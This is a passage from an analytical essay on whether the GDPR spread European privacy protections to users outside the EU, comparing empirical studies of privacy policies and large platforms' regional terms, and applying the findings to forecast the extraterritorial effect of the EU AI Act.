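Researchers are now building tools to examine many more policies, including those of small firms. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025) studies privacy policies in Switzerland, which brought its privacy law into line with the GDPR in 2023. It includes 120 policies in English, German, French and Italian, annotated for seven aspects of compliance with EU and Swiss law. Researchers can use these annotations to check whether an automated method gives correct results before applying it to thousands of other policies.

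Automated methods need this kind of check because even people find the task difficult. Linden and colleagues found that experts' readings of the same 15 policies led to different results on 19% of the compliance tests. Polisis differed from the experts on 21%, so it was almost as consistent with them as they were with each other. But a tool that reproduces expert labels will still fail to identify clauses as EU-only unless the labels record who has each right.

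The Swiss project also suggests how GDPR terms could reach small companies that never weighed the costs. Many small firms cannot afford a lawyer and may instead use a generator, an online service that produces a privacy policy from a template. *Automated Boilerplate* starts from the hypotheses that mainly small firms use generators and that generators improve compliance. If a supplier writes one template to satisfy the GDPR and sells it everywhere, a bakery in Ohio could end up promising its customers data portability because the template included it. That would be a de facto effect, but it would depend more on the supplier's choice of template than on the bakery's.

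Such promises made to Swiss customers since 2023 are not clear evidence of a de facto effect, because the companies may simply be following Swiss law.

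## Why another study found that most firms used one policy for both markets

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of firms used the same privacy policy for their US and EU websites. Frankenreiter found that most of the US sites that strengthened their policies in 2018 promised more to Europeans than to Americans. Both results can be right, because a company can put an EU-only clause in a policy that it shows to everyone. The two studies also covered different firms and different parts of the GDPR, and they give conflicting explanations of why some companies extend European protections to Americans.

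### US policies in 2014 and 2018

In *Contracting for Personal Data*, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler (2019) asked whether ordinary contract law suits deals over personal data. To answer, they had to separate what firms chose to promise from what the GDPR made them promise. While doing so, they noticed how much the GDPR had changed policies meant for Americans.

They compared the policies that 194 firms offered to people in the United States in 2014 and in August 2018. The firms came from seven online markets in which customers share a lot of personal data, such as dating, gaming, social networks and cloud computing. Pairs of law students read each policy independently and recorded which GDPR-related terms it contained. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler put the number of terms at 28, although their results list only 26. Of these, 21 became more common and five less common. A few examples show how much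 the changes varied:

| Term in the US policy | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors must follow the same policy | 19% | 54% |
| The firm deletes or anonymises data when a user closes an account | 8% | 48% |
| Users can see and correct their data | 63% | 77% |
| Users can have their data deleted or anonymised | 53% | 68% |
| The firm tells users about data breaches | 4% | 7% |
| Users must opt in before the firm shares or sells personal data | 38% | 9% |
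| Average of all terms | 19% | 27% |

The average was still low in 2018, at 27%. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler call this high compared with how well firms follow the FTC's voluntary privacy guidelines, but the earlier study they cite found that the average policy met 39% of those guidelines.

The GDPR probably caused much of the increase, but its exact share is hard to estimate. On average, the policies in force in 2014 dated from 2011, so the comparison also includes about seven years of ordinary change. Frankenreiter's comparison of April and October 2018 leaves much less time for such change. Still, most of the firms updated their policies around the time the GDPR took effect, and terms that the GDPR does not cover became less common. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler tracked seven of these terms, such as a ban on advertisements that track users, and found that their average frequency fell from 28%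 to 22%.

The GDPR may have caused some of the decline in those seven terms, so they are not a clean control group. The share of firms claiming a privacy seal or similar certification fell from 28% to 20%, and the share directing users to the FTC's complaints service fell from 10% to 2%. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler suspect that the GDPR crowded out these American arrangements. Some policies might therefore make more European-style promises to Americans without mentioning the FTC, which could act on them.

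Americans also lost some of their ability to enforce the firms' promises. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of firms with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, rose from 26% to 44%. The share that made users give up class actions rose from 21% to 38%. These changes may be unrelated to the GDPR, but they matter because few people would sue alone over a small loss.

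### What it means to use the same policy

For their 2024 article, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis hand-coded the privacy policies on 177 firms' US and EU websites. According to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two scholars, they examined policies from before and after the GDPR took effect, and three quarters of the firms used exactly the same wording for US and EU residents. Davis said they identified the spillover by comparing how closely the US and EU policies followed the GDPR. They needed the EU policies as a benchmark because compliance was far from perfect in the EU too.

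Under this benchmark, a firm is not blamed for denying Americans rights that it had not given Europeans either. But a firm that used one weak policy everywhere would give its American and European users the same few rights on paper. Davis himself said that many US policies still did not reflect compliance with the GDPR.

Using one policy was also common before the GDPR. Frankenreiter notes that Google and Facebook already showed essentially the same policy to Americans and Europeans. So did Amazon until 22 May 2018, when it rewrote the policies on its EU sites but not the American one. The 75% is hard to interpret without an earlier figure. If 90% of the firms had used one policy for both markets in 2017, the GDPR would have driven some of them to separate their markets, whereas if only 50% had, it would have driven some to adopt a single policy.

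### One imaginary policy under both methods

For example, an American language-learning app might show the same privacy policy on all its websites. The policy might let every user request a copy of their data, but list the six other rights that Frankenreiter's coders looked for, and the legal bases for using data, under the heading "If you live in the EEA".

Someone who compares the documents on the American and German sites finds the same text on both, so the app counts as treating the two markets the same. It would count as treating them differently under Frankenreiter's method, because his coders would give the policy nine points out of nine for EU users and one for US users. Both results are correct, but only the coding of rights shows that an American cannot demand deletion.

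Now suppose the company moves the European paragraph into a separate policy on its German site. Users' rights stay the same, but both results change. Comparing the documents now shows two different policies. Frankenreiter's coders scored an American service only on its US policy, which now contains only the right to a copy. The app therefore gets one point for both groups and counts as treating them equally.

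| How the app arranges its rights | Comparison of documents | Frankenreiter's coding of the US policy |
|---|---|---|
| One policy with an EU-only clause | Same | Different |
| European rights in a separate EU policy | Different | Same |
| One policy with all rights for everyone | Same | Same |

WhatsApp is an example of the second row. In April 2018, it posted a policy on its German site that set out users' GDPR rights at length, but it left its US policy unchanged from August 2016 until January 2020.

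Frankenreiter therefore probably missed some sites that kept European rights in a separate document when he counted 58 out of 150 that favoured EU users. At least 67 of his 357 US services had a separate European site, so a random sample of 150 would include about 28 of them. For roughly half of the 67, the EU policy changed noticeably more than the US one. If half of the 28 gave Europeans better terms, and those 14 were not already among the 58, the total would rise to 72 sites, or 48%. This estimate is rough because new text does not always contain new rights.

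The 75% figure doesn't show how many of the shared policies contained EU-only clauses. It would contradict Frankenreiter's finding only if most of these policies gave people in both markets the same GDPR rights.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also coded individual terms, so their data may contain the answer. But they do not explain in the abstract or the interview how they scored a right that a US policy reserved for Europeans, and they gave no rule for such clauses in their 2019 article. Their coders did look beyond the wording, ignoring promises of choice that users had no apparent way to exercise. If they still counted EU-only rights as present in a US policy, their figures overstate what Americans gained.

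### Different terms and different firms

The studies would probably have reached different results even if they had treated EU-only clauses the same way, because they covered different parts of the GDPR. A company can limit all nine of Frankenreiter's items to Europeans with a few words. Most of the terms that Davis and Marotta-Wurgler coded in 2019 concern how a firm runs its business, such as how it secures data and what it requires of contractors. Only two are rights to see, correct or delete one's data.

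Some of the largest increases were in promises about other companies that handle the data. The share of firms that said they had contracts governing how third parties could use it rose from 12% to 42%. To limit this protection to Europeans, a firm would have to agree two sets of terms with its payment processor, and the processor would have to know which customers were European. The increase therefore fits the cost-based explanation, but it is not conclusive, because many firms already offered rights to access and deletion in 2014, which left less room for those shares to rise.

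The results for these two rights also depend heavily on what coders accept. In August 2018, 68% of the firms let Americans have their data deleted or anonymised, whereas two months later the US sites in Frankenreiter's sample met an average of only 1.23 of his nine items for US users. But 53% of the firms had already offered deletion or anonymisation in 2014, two years before the EU adopted the GDPR. Many ran dating sites, social networks or message boards, where users have accounts they may want to edit or close. The high level in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of European influence, and the increase of 15 percentage points since 2014 is more informative.

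The firms differed in size too. Frankenreiter took his US sites mostly from the country's 500 most visited. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler included large firms such as Google and Amazon, but their median firm ranked about 22,000th in the world in 2018. A small firm is more likely to have only one website, and therefore only one policy. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's sample also had more adult and dating sites (48, about a quarter of the total), and Frankenreiter found equal treatment most likely among such sites.

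It is unclear how many of the 194 firms were also among the 177 in the later study. The overlap is probably large, because Davis said the researchers could test theories about spillovers with data they already had. If so, the large number of small, adult and dating sites would help explain why so many firms used a single policy.

### Comparing the explanations

Both pairs of samples contain some companies that gave Americans European protections without a legal duty to do so. The evidence on their motives is as follows:

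| Possible reason | Frankenreiter | Davis and Marotta-Wurgler in 2019 | Marotta-Wurgler and Davis in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard is cheaper | Evidence against: larger sites treated users alike more often | Not tested, but the growth in promises about contractors fits | Supported |
| Staff or offices in the EU | Not tested | Not tested | Strongest predictor |
| Reputation | Supported by the result for dating and adult sites | Some support from differences between markets | Worth further study |
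| Fear of EU sanctions | Not tested directly, but the result for size fits | Not tested | Not supported |

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis say their results are consistent with the idea that firms extend EU standards because complying with different standards within one firm is costly. The shared policies fit this explanation, since a second document takes time to write and update. But adding "If you live in the EEA" to a shared policy takes almost no work, so the 75% is stronger evidence that separate documents are costly than that separate rights are.

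They also found that terms that are cheap to comply with spread more often. These terms have a small m in the formula given earlier, so even a modest saving from using a single version justifies extending them. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that even the cheap terms cost something and that firms had no need to offer them in the United States. However, a firm that only wanted to impress its customers would also start with its cheapest promises, so the finding does not show whether firms extended the terms to save money or to improve their reputation.

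Frankenreiter's result for size covers only large websites. Small firms might often treat both markets equally to save money, and the very largest might often do so to protect their reputations or placate regulators. Firms in between would differentiate most. This is a guess, but it would make the two studies compatible and could be tested on a sample with firms of all sizes.

### Why offices in Europe might matter

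The best predictor of spillover in the 2024 study was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that compliance professionals share norms and resources across countries through their networks. In the interview, Marotta-Wurgler said the American arm of a global firm takes the GDPR more seriously when colleagues in Europe say it is a big deal.

This doesn't contradict Frankenreiter's finding that the share of EU visitors made no clear difference, because a website can have many European readers without employing anyone in Europe, and a firm can have an office in Dublin while most of its customers are American. Large firms are also more likely to have foreign offices. Frankenreiter did not include offices in his regression, so part of the apparent effect of size could be an effect of European staff.

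Compliance networks are a plausible explanation, but so is the GDPR's unclear scope. Since the law can cover the activities of an EU office wherever the customers are, a cautious lawyer at a firm with a Paris office had more reason to protect Americans than a lawyer at a firm without one. If networks matter, a European office with privacy lawyers should have more influence than one with only salespeople, whereas if firms are worried about the law's scope, any office connected with the processing might be enough.

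### Enforcement and fear of sanctions

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that firms put GDPR terms in their US policies because they feared sanctions if someone applied those policies to EU residents. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) seem to disagree. In *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, they argue that the EU's willingness to enforce its rules strongly was the main reason the GDPR changed companies' behaviour worldwide.

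Mahieu and colleagues studied 35 multinational airlines and social media companies that operated in both Canada and the EU. In the lead-up to the GDPR, they recruited people in both places to ask the companies for their personal data, then compared the responses with those in studies from 2013. Companies had become better at complying with Canadians' requests. Canada's federal privacy law had not changed in the meantime, so a new Canadian duty cannot explain the improvement. But Canadian law already gave people a right of access, so the companies were getting better at honoring an existing right rather than voluntarily extending a new one.

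The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different decisions. The threat of fines can make an airline hire staff and build a reliable procedure for answering Europeans. The airline may then use the same procedure for Canadians to save money, even if it doesn't fear that an EU regulator will punish it over a Canadian's request. Cost would then explain why the protection reached people outside the EU, but the spillover would still depend on enforcement, because the airline might never have built the procedure without the threat of fines.

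### Reputation and what customers can see

The evidence on reputation comes mainly from differences between markets. Frankenreiter grouped dating and adult sites into one category, which was the most likely to show equal treatment. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler looked at them separately and found that adult sites were more likely than firms in other markets to promise strong security, while dating sites were less likely to adopt security measures or build privacy into their operations. They suggest that dating site users may not notice these protections.

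Both results are what we would expect if dating sites cared about their reputation, because customers can read that they may delete their profiles but can't check how the company stores them. The results also suggest that concern for reputation doesn't reliably lead firms to extend the parts of the GDPR that users don't see. Davis said the signalling explanation, in which firms advertise their compliance with a higher standard, deserved more research.

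### What evidence could settle the question

Researchers could resolve much of the apparent disagreement by coding the same firms in both ways. They would collect each firm's US and EU policies from 2017 and late 2018, and record whether each term applied to Americans, Europeans or both. This would show how many policies shared by both markets contained EU-only clauses, and whether firms had become more or less likely to use one policy for both markets. They should score terms about a firm's internal practices separately from terms about user rights, because a combined average can hide a large change in only one of them.

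Policies alone can't show how firms respond when someone uses a right. A study modelled on the work of Mahieu and colleagues could send deletion requests from Germany and from a US state without a general privacy law to the same firms, some with EU-only clauses and others that promise deletion to everyone. The privacy professionals whom Frankenreiter interviewed would expect the firms with EU-only clauses to refuse the Americans. If most of those firms deleted the Americans' data anyway, the wording of policies would be a poor guide to how firms treat people outside the EU.

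Separating the motives would take longer. One approach is to follow firms that open their first European office and compare changes in how they treat Americans with changes at similar firms without one. Such a study would also have to account for US state privacy laws.

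## How large platforms divided their users by region

Facebook, Google and Microsoft responded to the GDPR quite differently, according to their own documents, though all three are usually cited as companies that applied it worldwide. In 2018, Microsoft promised GDPR rights to its consumer customers everywhere. Facebook offered similar settings to everyone but moved about 1.5 billion users to contracts outside the EU. Google sent all its users a clearer privacy policy and said it was not changing how it processed their data.

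The benefit to users outside the EU depends on what the company promised, what its product does and who can hold it to account. A "delete" button is a product setting that the company can remove, and it works only on the data it covers. A right to deletion can cover data the button doesn't, but it does little for users if nobody can enforce it.

### Facebook's promise and its move out of Ireland

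On 17 April 2018, Facebook executives Egan and Beringer (2018) announced in *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone* that Facebook would ask all its users to review some privacy choices, including whether it could use data from other websites to show them ads. Facebook also offered tools globally for viewing, deleting and downloading personal data, which it had designed with the GDPR in mind. Egan and Beringer wrote that there was "nothing different about the controls and protections" in different parts of the world.

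Facebook's promise to users outside the EU was mainly about settings. The Associated Press reported in *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018) that Facebook had not promised European-style rights around the globe. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said only that the company would apply the EU law globally "in spirit".

On the day of the announcement, Facebook also confirmed that from May only Europeans would have contracts with its Irish company, according to Reuters' *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach* (2018). Until then, all users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with the Irish company.

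| Where users lived | Users in December 2017 | Contracting entity before | Contracting entity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 239 million | US company | US company |
| Europe | 370 million | Irish company | Irish company |
| Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America | 1.52 billion | Irish company | US company |

The change mattered because the GDPR covers an EU company's activities wherever its users are, as with the French car-sharing app that has customers in Morocco. Without the change, a Facebook user in Kenya would probably have had GDPR rights from 25 May. Facebook was therefore moving people out of the law's scope just before it took effect.

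Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, told Reuters that these users would no longer be able to complain to the Irish regulator or go to the Irish courts. He also expected Facebook to have more freedom in handling data such as their browsing history, which US law protects less.

Facebook replied that it applied the same privacy protections everywhere, whichever company a user had a contract with. It said it made the change because EU law requires privacy notices to use particular legal terms, such as the legal basis for processing, that don't exist in US law. That is a reason to write a separate notice for Europeans, but Facebook could have done so without changing anyone's contract.

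A better explanation is that Facebook wanted to reduce its legal risk. The change reduced the number of people who could complain and made it harder for EU regulators to penalise Facebook for its conduct elsewhere, although it did not lower the maximum fine, which depends on worldwide turnover. The change also cost little, since Facebook could keep one set of privacy tools for everyone.

Whether the GDPR applies depends on which company's activities the data processing is part of, so changing the contract does not settle the question. If staff in Dublin had continued to decide how Facebook used Kenyans' data, a regulator could have argued that the GDPR still applied.

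Microsoft's LinkedIn made the same change on 8 May 2018. It told Reuters that all its members were entitled to the same privacy protections and that it had merely "streamlined the contract location".

After the United Kingdom left the EU, Google and Facebook moved British users from their Irish companies to their American ones. Google announced its move in February 2020 and Facebook in December, according to *Potential insurance issues arising from corporate forum shopping*, an article by the law firm Kennedys. Infolaw's *Facebook moves UK users from EU to US terms* reported that Twitter planned to keep its British users' contracts in Dublin.

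British users lost less than Kenyans had in 2018, because the UK had kept its own version of the GDPR. A Google spokesperson said this law would still cover British users, according to Research Live's *Google to move UK accounts to US*. These users could also still complain to the British regulator. The effect of changing which company users contract with therefore depends largely on the law of their country.

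### Face recognition and the limits of US enforcement

Facebook's April 2018 announcement openly stated one difference between regions. Egan and Beringer wrote that people in the EU and Canada could now choose to turn on face recognition. Facebook had offered the technology in most of the world for more than six years, and many users outside the EU and Canada had it on without having chosen it.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), Facebook began suggesting in 2010 which friends a user might want to tag in a photo. It did this by analyzing each user's photos and creating a template of their face. The feature was on unless the user turned it off.

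In December 2017, Facebook introduced a setting that controlled all its uses of face recognition. Over the next few months, it notified existing users and then moved them to the new setting, keeping their earlier choice. Face recognition therefore stayed on for those who had never turned the old feature off. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that Facebook was introducing the change in the United States on an opt-out basis.

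About 60 million Facebook users never got the new face recognition setting. Roughly half were Americans who had not seen the notice three times, and the other half joined after April 2018. Facebook's revised data policy said that it used face recognition "if you have it turned on", but for these users it was on by default. The U.S. Department of Justice therefore alleged that the policy was deceptive.

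The American complaint alleged that Facebook had described its face recognition settings inaccurately, not that the default itself was illegal. Many of the users Facebook had moved to the new setting also had face recognition on without having chosen it, but this charge did not cover them. Facebook could have avoided the charge by telling the users it did cover that face recognition was on unless they turned it off. Under the GDPR, a regulator would have asked whether users had given explicit consent to the use of their biometric data.

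Face recognition was one of six counts in the complaint, so no one can say how much of the $5 billion penalty was due to it. Most of the complaint concerned data that Facebook had shared with app developers. The FTC cannot normally impose a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive privacy promise. The government could seek such a large sum because Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC order not to misrepresent its privacy controls, and each violation of that order carried a penalty of up to $42,530.

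Under its settlement with the FTC, Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product for 20 years, including on WhatsApp and Instagram (FTC, 2019). It must also get users' express consent before using face recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told them. The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two.

Consumer Reports, a consumer group, had earlier complained to the FTC that some Americans lacked the new face recognition setting. After the FTC settled with Facebook, Consumer Reports (2019) objected that the settlement placed no new restrictions on how Facebook could collect or use data. This slightly overstates the case, since the settlement restricts new uses of face recognition and bans the use of security phone numbers for advertising. But it did not change Facebook's basic business of collecting data for advertising. The FTC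 defended the size of the penalty, saying it probably could not have won a larger one in court.

The Washington Times (2019) reported that Facebook abandoned the old tagging setting in September 2019. Users who still had it would get the newer setting, which would stay off unless they turned it on. Facebook had offered Europeans that choice more than 16 months earlier. The change followed the FTC settlement and an August appeals court decision that let a class action over face recognition proceed. The suit relied on an Illinois biometric data law that lets individuals sue. American enforcement is therefore a more likely cause of the change than the GDPR.

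The case also shows why a right copied from the GDPR is weaker for someone who cannot go to an EU regulator. Suppose that in 2018 a company promised everyone a right to deletion but refused a request from a user in Texas. A user in Germany could have complained to a data protection authority, which has to handle complaints and can order the company to delete the data. The Texan could have reported the company to the FTC, but the FTC does not resolve individual complaints and chooses which cases to pursue. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. In a contract claim, the Texan would probably have had to show that the refusal caused a loss.

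The same promise can also protect users less in an American privacy policy than in a European one. EU regulators and courts decide what the GDPR's right to deletion includes, whereas the FTC judges whether a promise is deceptive by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. A company that promises Americans "GDPR rights" therefore does not necessarily have to follow every European decision about what those rights include.

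A voluntary promise still has some legal force, because the government could act against Facebook over a statement that general US law did not require it to make.

### What Google, Amazon and Microsoft changed

Google's announcement is weaker evidence of a worldwide effect than its reputation suggests. In *Our preparations for Europe’s new data protection law*, Malcolm (2018), a Google lawyer, committed the company to complying with the GDPR in the services it provides in the EU. Google was also making its privacy policy easier to understand and would email all its users about it, but Malcolm added that "nothing is changing about your current settings or how your information is processed".

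Google also improved tools that people around the world already used. For example, it added more services to its data download tool, available since 2011, and let people schedule regular downloads. Americans could benefit from these changes without gaining a new right. Other changes were regional. Google introduced Family Link, an app for managing children's accounts, throughout the EU to obtain the parental consent that the GDPR requires.

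Amazon, which Frankenreiter found had rewritten only its EU policies, already had separate national websites, so posting different policies was easy.

Microsoft went furthest, announcing on 21 May that it would extend the rights "at the heart of GDPR" to all its consumer customers worldwide (Microsoft, 2018). It listed the rights to know what data it collects, to correct and delete that data, and to take it elsewhere. It included the commitment in its new privacy statement and provided an online dashboard for using these rights. This did not give customers outside the EU access to an EU regulator.

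Rustad and Koenig cited Microsoft's decision to extend GDPR rights to users outside Europe as an example of companies saving money with a single standard. Microsoft gave a different reason, that privacy is a fundamental human right and the foundation of trust. Cost may still have been a factor. More than 1,600 Microsoft engineers had worked on GDPR projects, and once they had built the tools for Europeans, offering them to others was probably cheap. Microsoft had also supported a national privacy law in the United States since 2005, so its decision doesn't fit the theory that companies extended GDPR rights to prevent such a law. It may have hoped to influence the law's content.

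Microsoft's promise to extend GDPR rights to users worldwide did not cover everything the group did. Its subsidiary LinkedIn had moved non-European members to an American contract less than two weeks earlier. These decisions are compatible because a company can offer people the same rights while reducing the number who can enforce them in Europe.

Microsoft's contracts also set privacy requirements for every supplier that handles personal data on its behalf, wherever the people concerned live (Microsoft, 2024). Suppliers may collect only the data they need for the job and keep them no longer than necessary. Both rules resemble GDPR principles. A call centre in Ohio working for Microsoft would have to follow them even if it served only American customers.

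Suppliers must confirm each year that they comply with these rules, and new suppliers cannot start work until they have done so, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. Under Microsoft's *SSPA Program Guide*, a supplier that leaves new compliance tasks unfinished for 90 days risks deactivation in the system Microsoft uses to pay its bills. A small supplier may worry more about deactivation than about the FTC, but only Microsoft can impose it, not the customers whose data the supplier holds.

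For users' rights, however, the requirements depend on local law. Microsoft defines a "Data Subject Right" as a right to access, delete, export or object to the use of one's data "if required by Law". A supplier would not automatically have to help with a request from an American whose right exists only because Microsoft promised it, though Microsoft could still instruct the supplier to delete the data. The document also draws on American health privacy law and a Quebec statute, so by 2024 Microsoft's standard was no longer simply a copy of the GDPR.

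### WhatsApp's two policies

WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, distinguished between European and American users more clearly than Facebook did. In 2018 it set out GDPR rights only in its European policy, and it updated its terms in January 2021, again with separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world.

WhatsApp said that its privacy policy update did not change how it shared data with Facebook in Europe. Elsewhere, the policy let Facebook's companies use WhatsApp account information for purposes including suggesting friends and showing ads. The update drew attention to a regional difference that already existed, since much of this sharing dated from 2016.

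WhatsApp threatened to restrict the accounts of people who refused the new terms, but backed down after groups from around the world protested, according to EPIC's *Facebook Privacy* page. Users outside Europe gained no new right from this, and their version of the policy still allowed more sharing than the European one.

### Terms that still differ

Google's documents show how a company can offer much the same tools worldwide while giving users different rights. Under its regional terms of service, people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have a contract with Google Ireland Limited. The American version, Google (2024), names Google LLC, a California company that operates under US law.

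Google's privacy policy also separates users by region, directing people whose data come under EU or UK law to a section on "European requirements" (Google 2024). *The service claims to be GDPR compliant for European users*, Dr_Jeff's entry in a public database of website terms, quotes a Google clause that gives these people the right to object to Google's use of their data and to restrict that use.

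By July 2026, Google also had a section on the privacy laws of US states. It tells Americans that these laws provide rights to access, correct and delete their data, and that many also let people opt out of targeted advertising and certain forms of profiling. The differences between a German and an American user are roughly as follows:

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting entity | Google Ireland Limited | Google LLC |
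| Tools to export or delete data and turn off personalised ads | Yes | Yes |
| Legal right to object to other uses of personal data | Yes, with exceptions | No general right |
| Legal rights over targeted advertising | Consent or objection under EU law | Opt-out in many states with privacy laws |
| Where to complain | Data protection authority | State authorities or the FTC |

An American who deletes their search history in their Google account may have the same experience as a German. Their experiences differ when they want something the tools do not offer, or when Google refuses a request.

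Advertising on other companies' websites differs more visibly by region. Google requires sites that use its advertising tools to ask visitors in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland for consent, according to its *Help with the EU user consent policy*. Under this policy, an American site that shows Google ads has to ask its French visitors but need not ask its American ones.

Google's consent policy helps explain why so many sites show consent notices depending on the visitor's location. Google is a large supplier of advertising technology, and it asks its customers to follow European consent rules only where European law or a similar law applies. It introduced the policy in 2015, updated it on the day the GDPR took effect and added Swiss users in July 2024. A single supplier can thus spread an EU standard to websites around the world, though most of the benefit goes to European visitors.

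Training AI models on personal data has created further differences. Google tells users that it uses publicly available information to help train its models. US state privacy laws generally do not protect such information, but the GDPR does if it is personal data. A German whose name and employer appear on a public web page may object to Google's use of them and complain to a regulator if Google refuses, although the GDPR allows a company to continue if it has compelling reasons. An American would usually have no privacy right to rely on.

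In April 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on their conversations with its chatbot. It notified users, gave them a form for objecting and began training on 27 May 2025. Meta had already used Americans' public posts for training without offering them a similar general right to object. However, it did not give Europeans the opt-in choice that they had received for face recognition.

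LinkedIn's terms differed mainly in timing. By September 2024, it was using American members' data by default to train AI models that generate text, with a setting that let them opt out. It extended the practice to the EU on 3 November 2025, with the same default and a similar setting. Only the Europeans, however, had a general legal right to object if LinkedIn removed the setting or ignored their choice.

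On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in most countries to personalise the ads and posts they see. It initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea. Americans could still adjust some advertising preferences, but the only way to keep these conversations out of ad personalisation was not to use the chatbot.

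## What the GDPR findings predict for the EU AI Act

The GDPR studies suggest that companies will apply a duty under the EU's AI Act only in Europe if they can switch it on by location or limit it with a clause in their terms. Duties that change an AI model before its release are more likely to benefit people elsewhere. The GDPR studies offer much less evidence about such duties, because researchers mostly measured what companies show and promise on their websites, not how they build their products.

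### Whom the Act covers and what it requires

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Under Article 2, it covers deployers in the EU and providers anywhere in the world that put a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

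An American firm that sells CV-sorting software to an employer in Munich therefore has to comply with the Act. An Indian firm that runs such software in Bangalore and sends the rankings to Munich has to comply too. An American firm that sells the software only to American employers does not have to comply, so any change it makes because of the Act would be a de facto effect.

The duties take effect in stages. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives these dates:

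| Kind of duty | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | No social scoring or emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Technical documentation, plus safety testing for the most powerful models | 2 August 2025 |
| Notices and labels | Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for hiring or credit scoring software | 2 December 2027 |
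| High-risk AI in regulated products | The same duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Two additions took effect on 2 December 2026. One bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which brings the number of prohibited practices to nine, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* web page. The other requires certain systems that were on the market before August 2026 to mark the content they generate as artificial.

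The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This law, signed on 8 July 2026, is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR and the cookie rules. It cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore still don't know in detail what a compliant system must do, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of building a separate version for other markets.

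Most websites reacted to the GDPR only around the time it began to apply. If AI companies behave similarly, most of their response to the AI Act's high-risk rules will come in late 2027. They may have to start earlier, since testing a medical device takes longer than editing a privacy policy. Even so, a lack of visible change in 2026 would be little evidence against a later effect.

### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast

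*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) contains the most detailed forecast. It analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, before ChatGPT was released and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. It predicted a de facto effect for parts of the Act, especially among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

They adapt Bradford's five conditions. They broaden market size into "favourable market properties", which also include how many companies sell in several regions and how few companies dominate the market. They keep stringent rules and capable regulators. They extend inelasticity to customers outside the EU, who might switch to a rival if compliance makes a product slower or more expensive. They replace non-divisibility with a comparison between the cost of selling one version and the cost of selling two.

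Their comparison can be written as follows. A company that stays in the EU will sell its EU-compliant version elsewhere if

D + K > (Rₙ − Rₑ) + (Vₑ − Vₙ)

D is the cost of building and maintaining a second version, and K is the fixed cost of making that version lawful outside the EU. Rₑ and Rₙ are the revenues outside the EU from the compliant and the non-compliant version, and Vₑ and Vₙ are each version's compliance costs that grow with sales. The left side corresponds to F in the earlier formula, and the right side to N(m − g).

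D depends mainly on how early in production the two versions have to diverge, or "fork" in Siegmann and Anderljung's term. A developer chooses a design, collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for a particular use and adds an interface. If a rule requires different training data, a second version may need a second round of training. But the developer can comply at the end if the rule only requires a sentence telling users that they are talking to a machine. Tesla, for instance, used a software update to reduce Autopilot's capabilities in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

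Compliance costs that grow with the number of customers can be large even when software costs almost nothing to copy. Human oversight, for example, may require more staff as customers are added, much as Facebook needs more content moderators for more users. The Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. We can't tell from either estimate whether a single worldwide version would be cheaper, because that depends on how much of the cost a company pays only once.

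Siegmann and Anderljung reach different conclusions for different systems:

| System or duty | De facto effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Likely, if the AI rules add something new | Makers of medical devices tend to sell one product worldwide |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | A second round of training is costly, but may be unnecessary |
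| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Depends on whether customers value compliance |
| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Buyers may want the strictest standard |
| Notices to users | Likely for some, but weak | Cheap to extend, but also cheap to confine |
| Credit scoring, education, infrastructure and policing | Unlikely | Markets are national or the user is a government |
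| Prohibited uses | Mostly unlikely | A ban removes a product and leaves no compliant version to export |

They expect the risk management duty for high-risk systems to spread beyond the EU because many companies already manage risk centrally and a new procedure is largely a fixed cost. They are less sure that the data requirements will spread. Better training data would normally benefit every customer, but the proposal also required data to suit the place where the system would be used. If regulators read this as a demand for European data, companies would have to train separate regional versions.

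### What their view of the GDPR rests on

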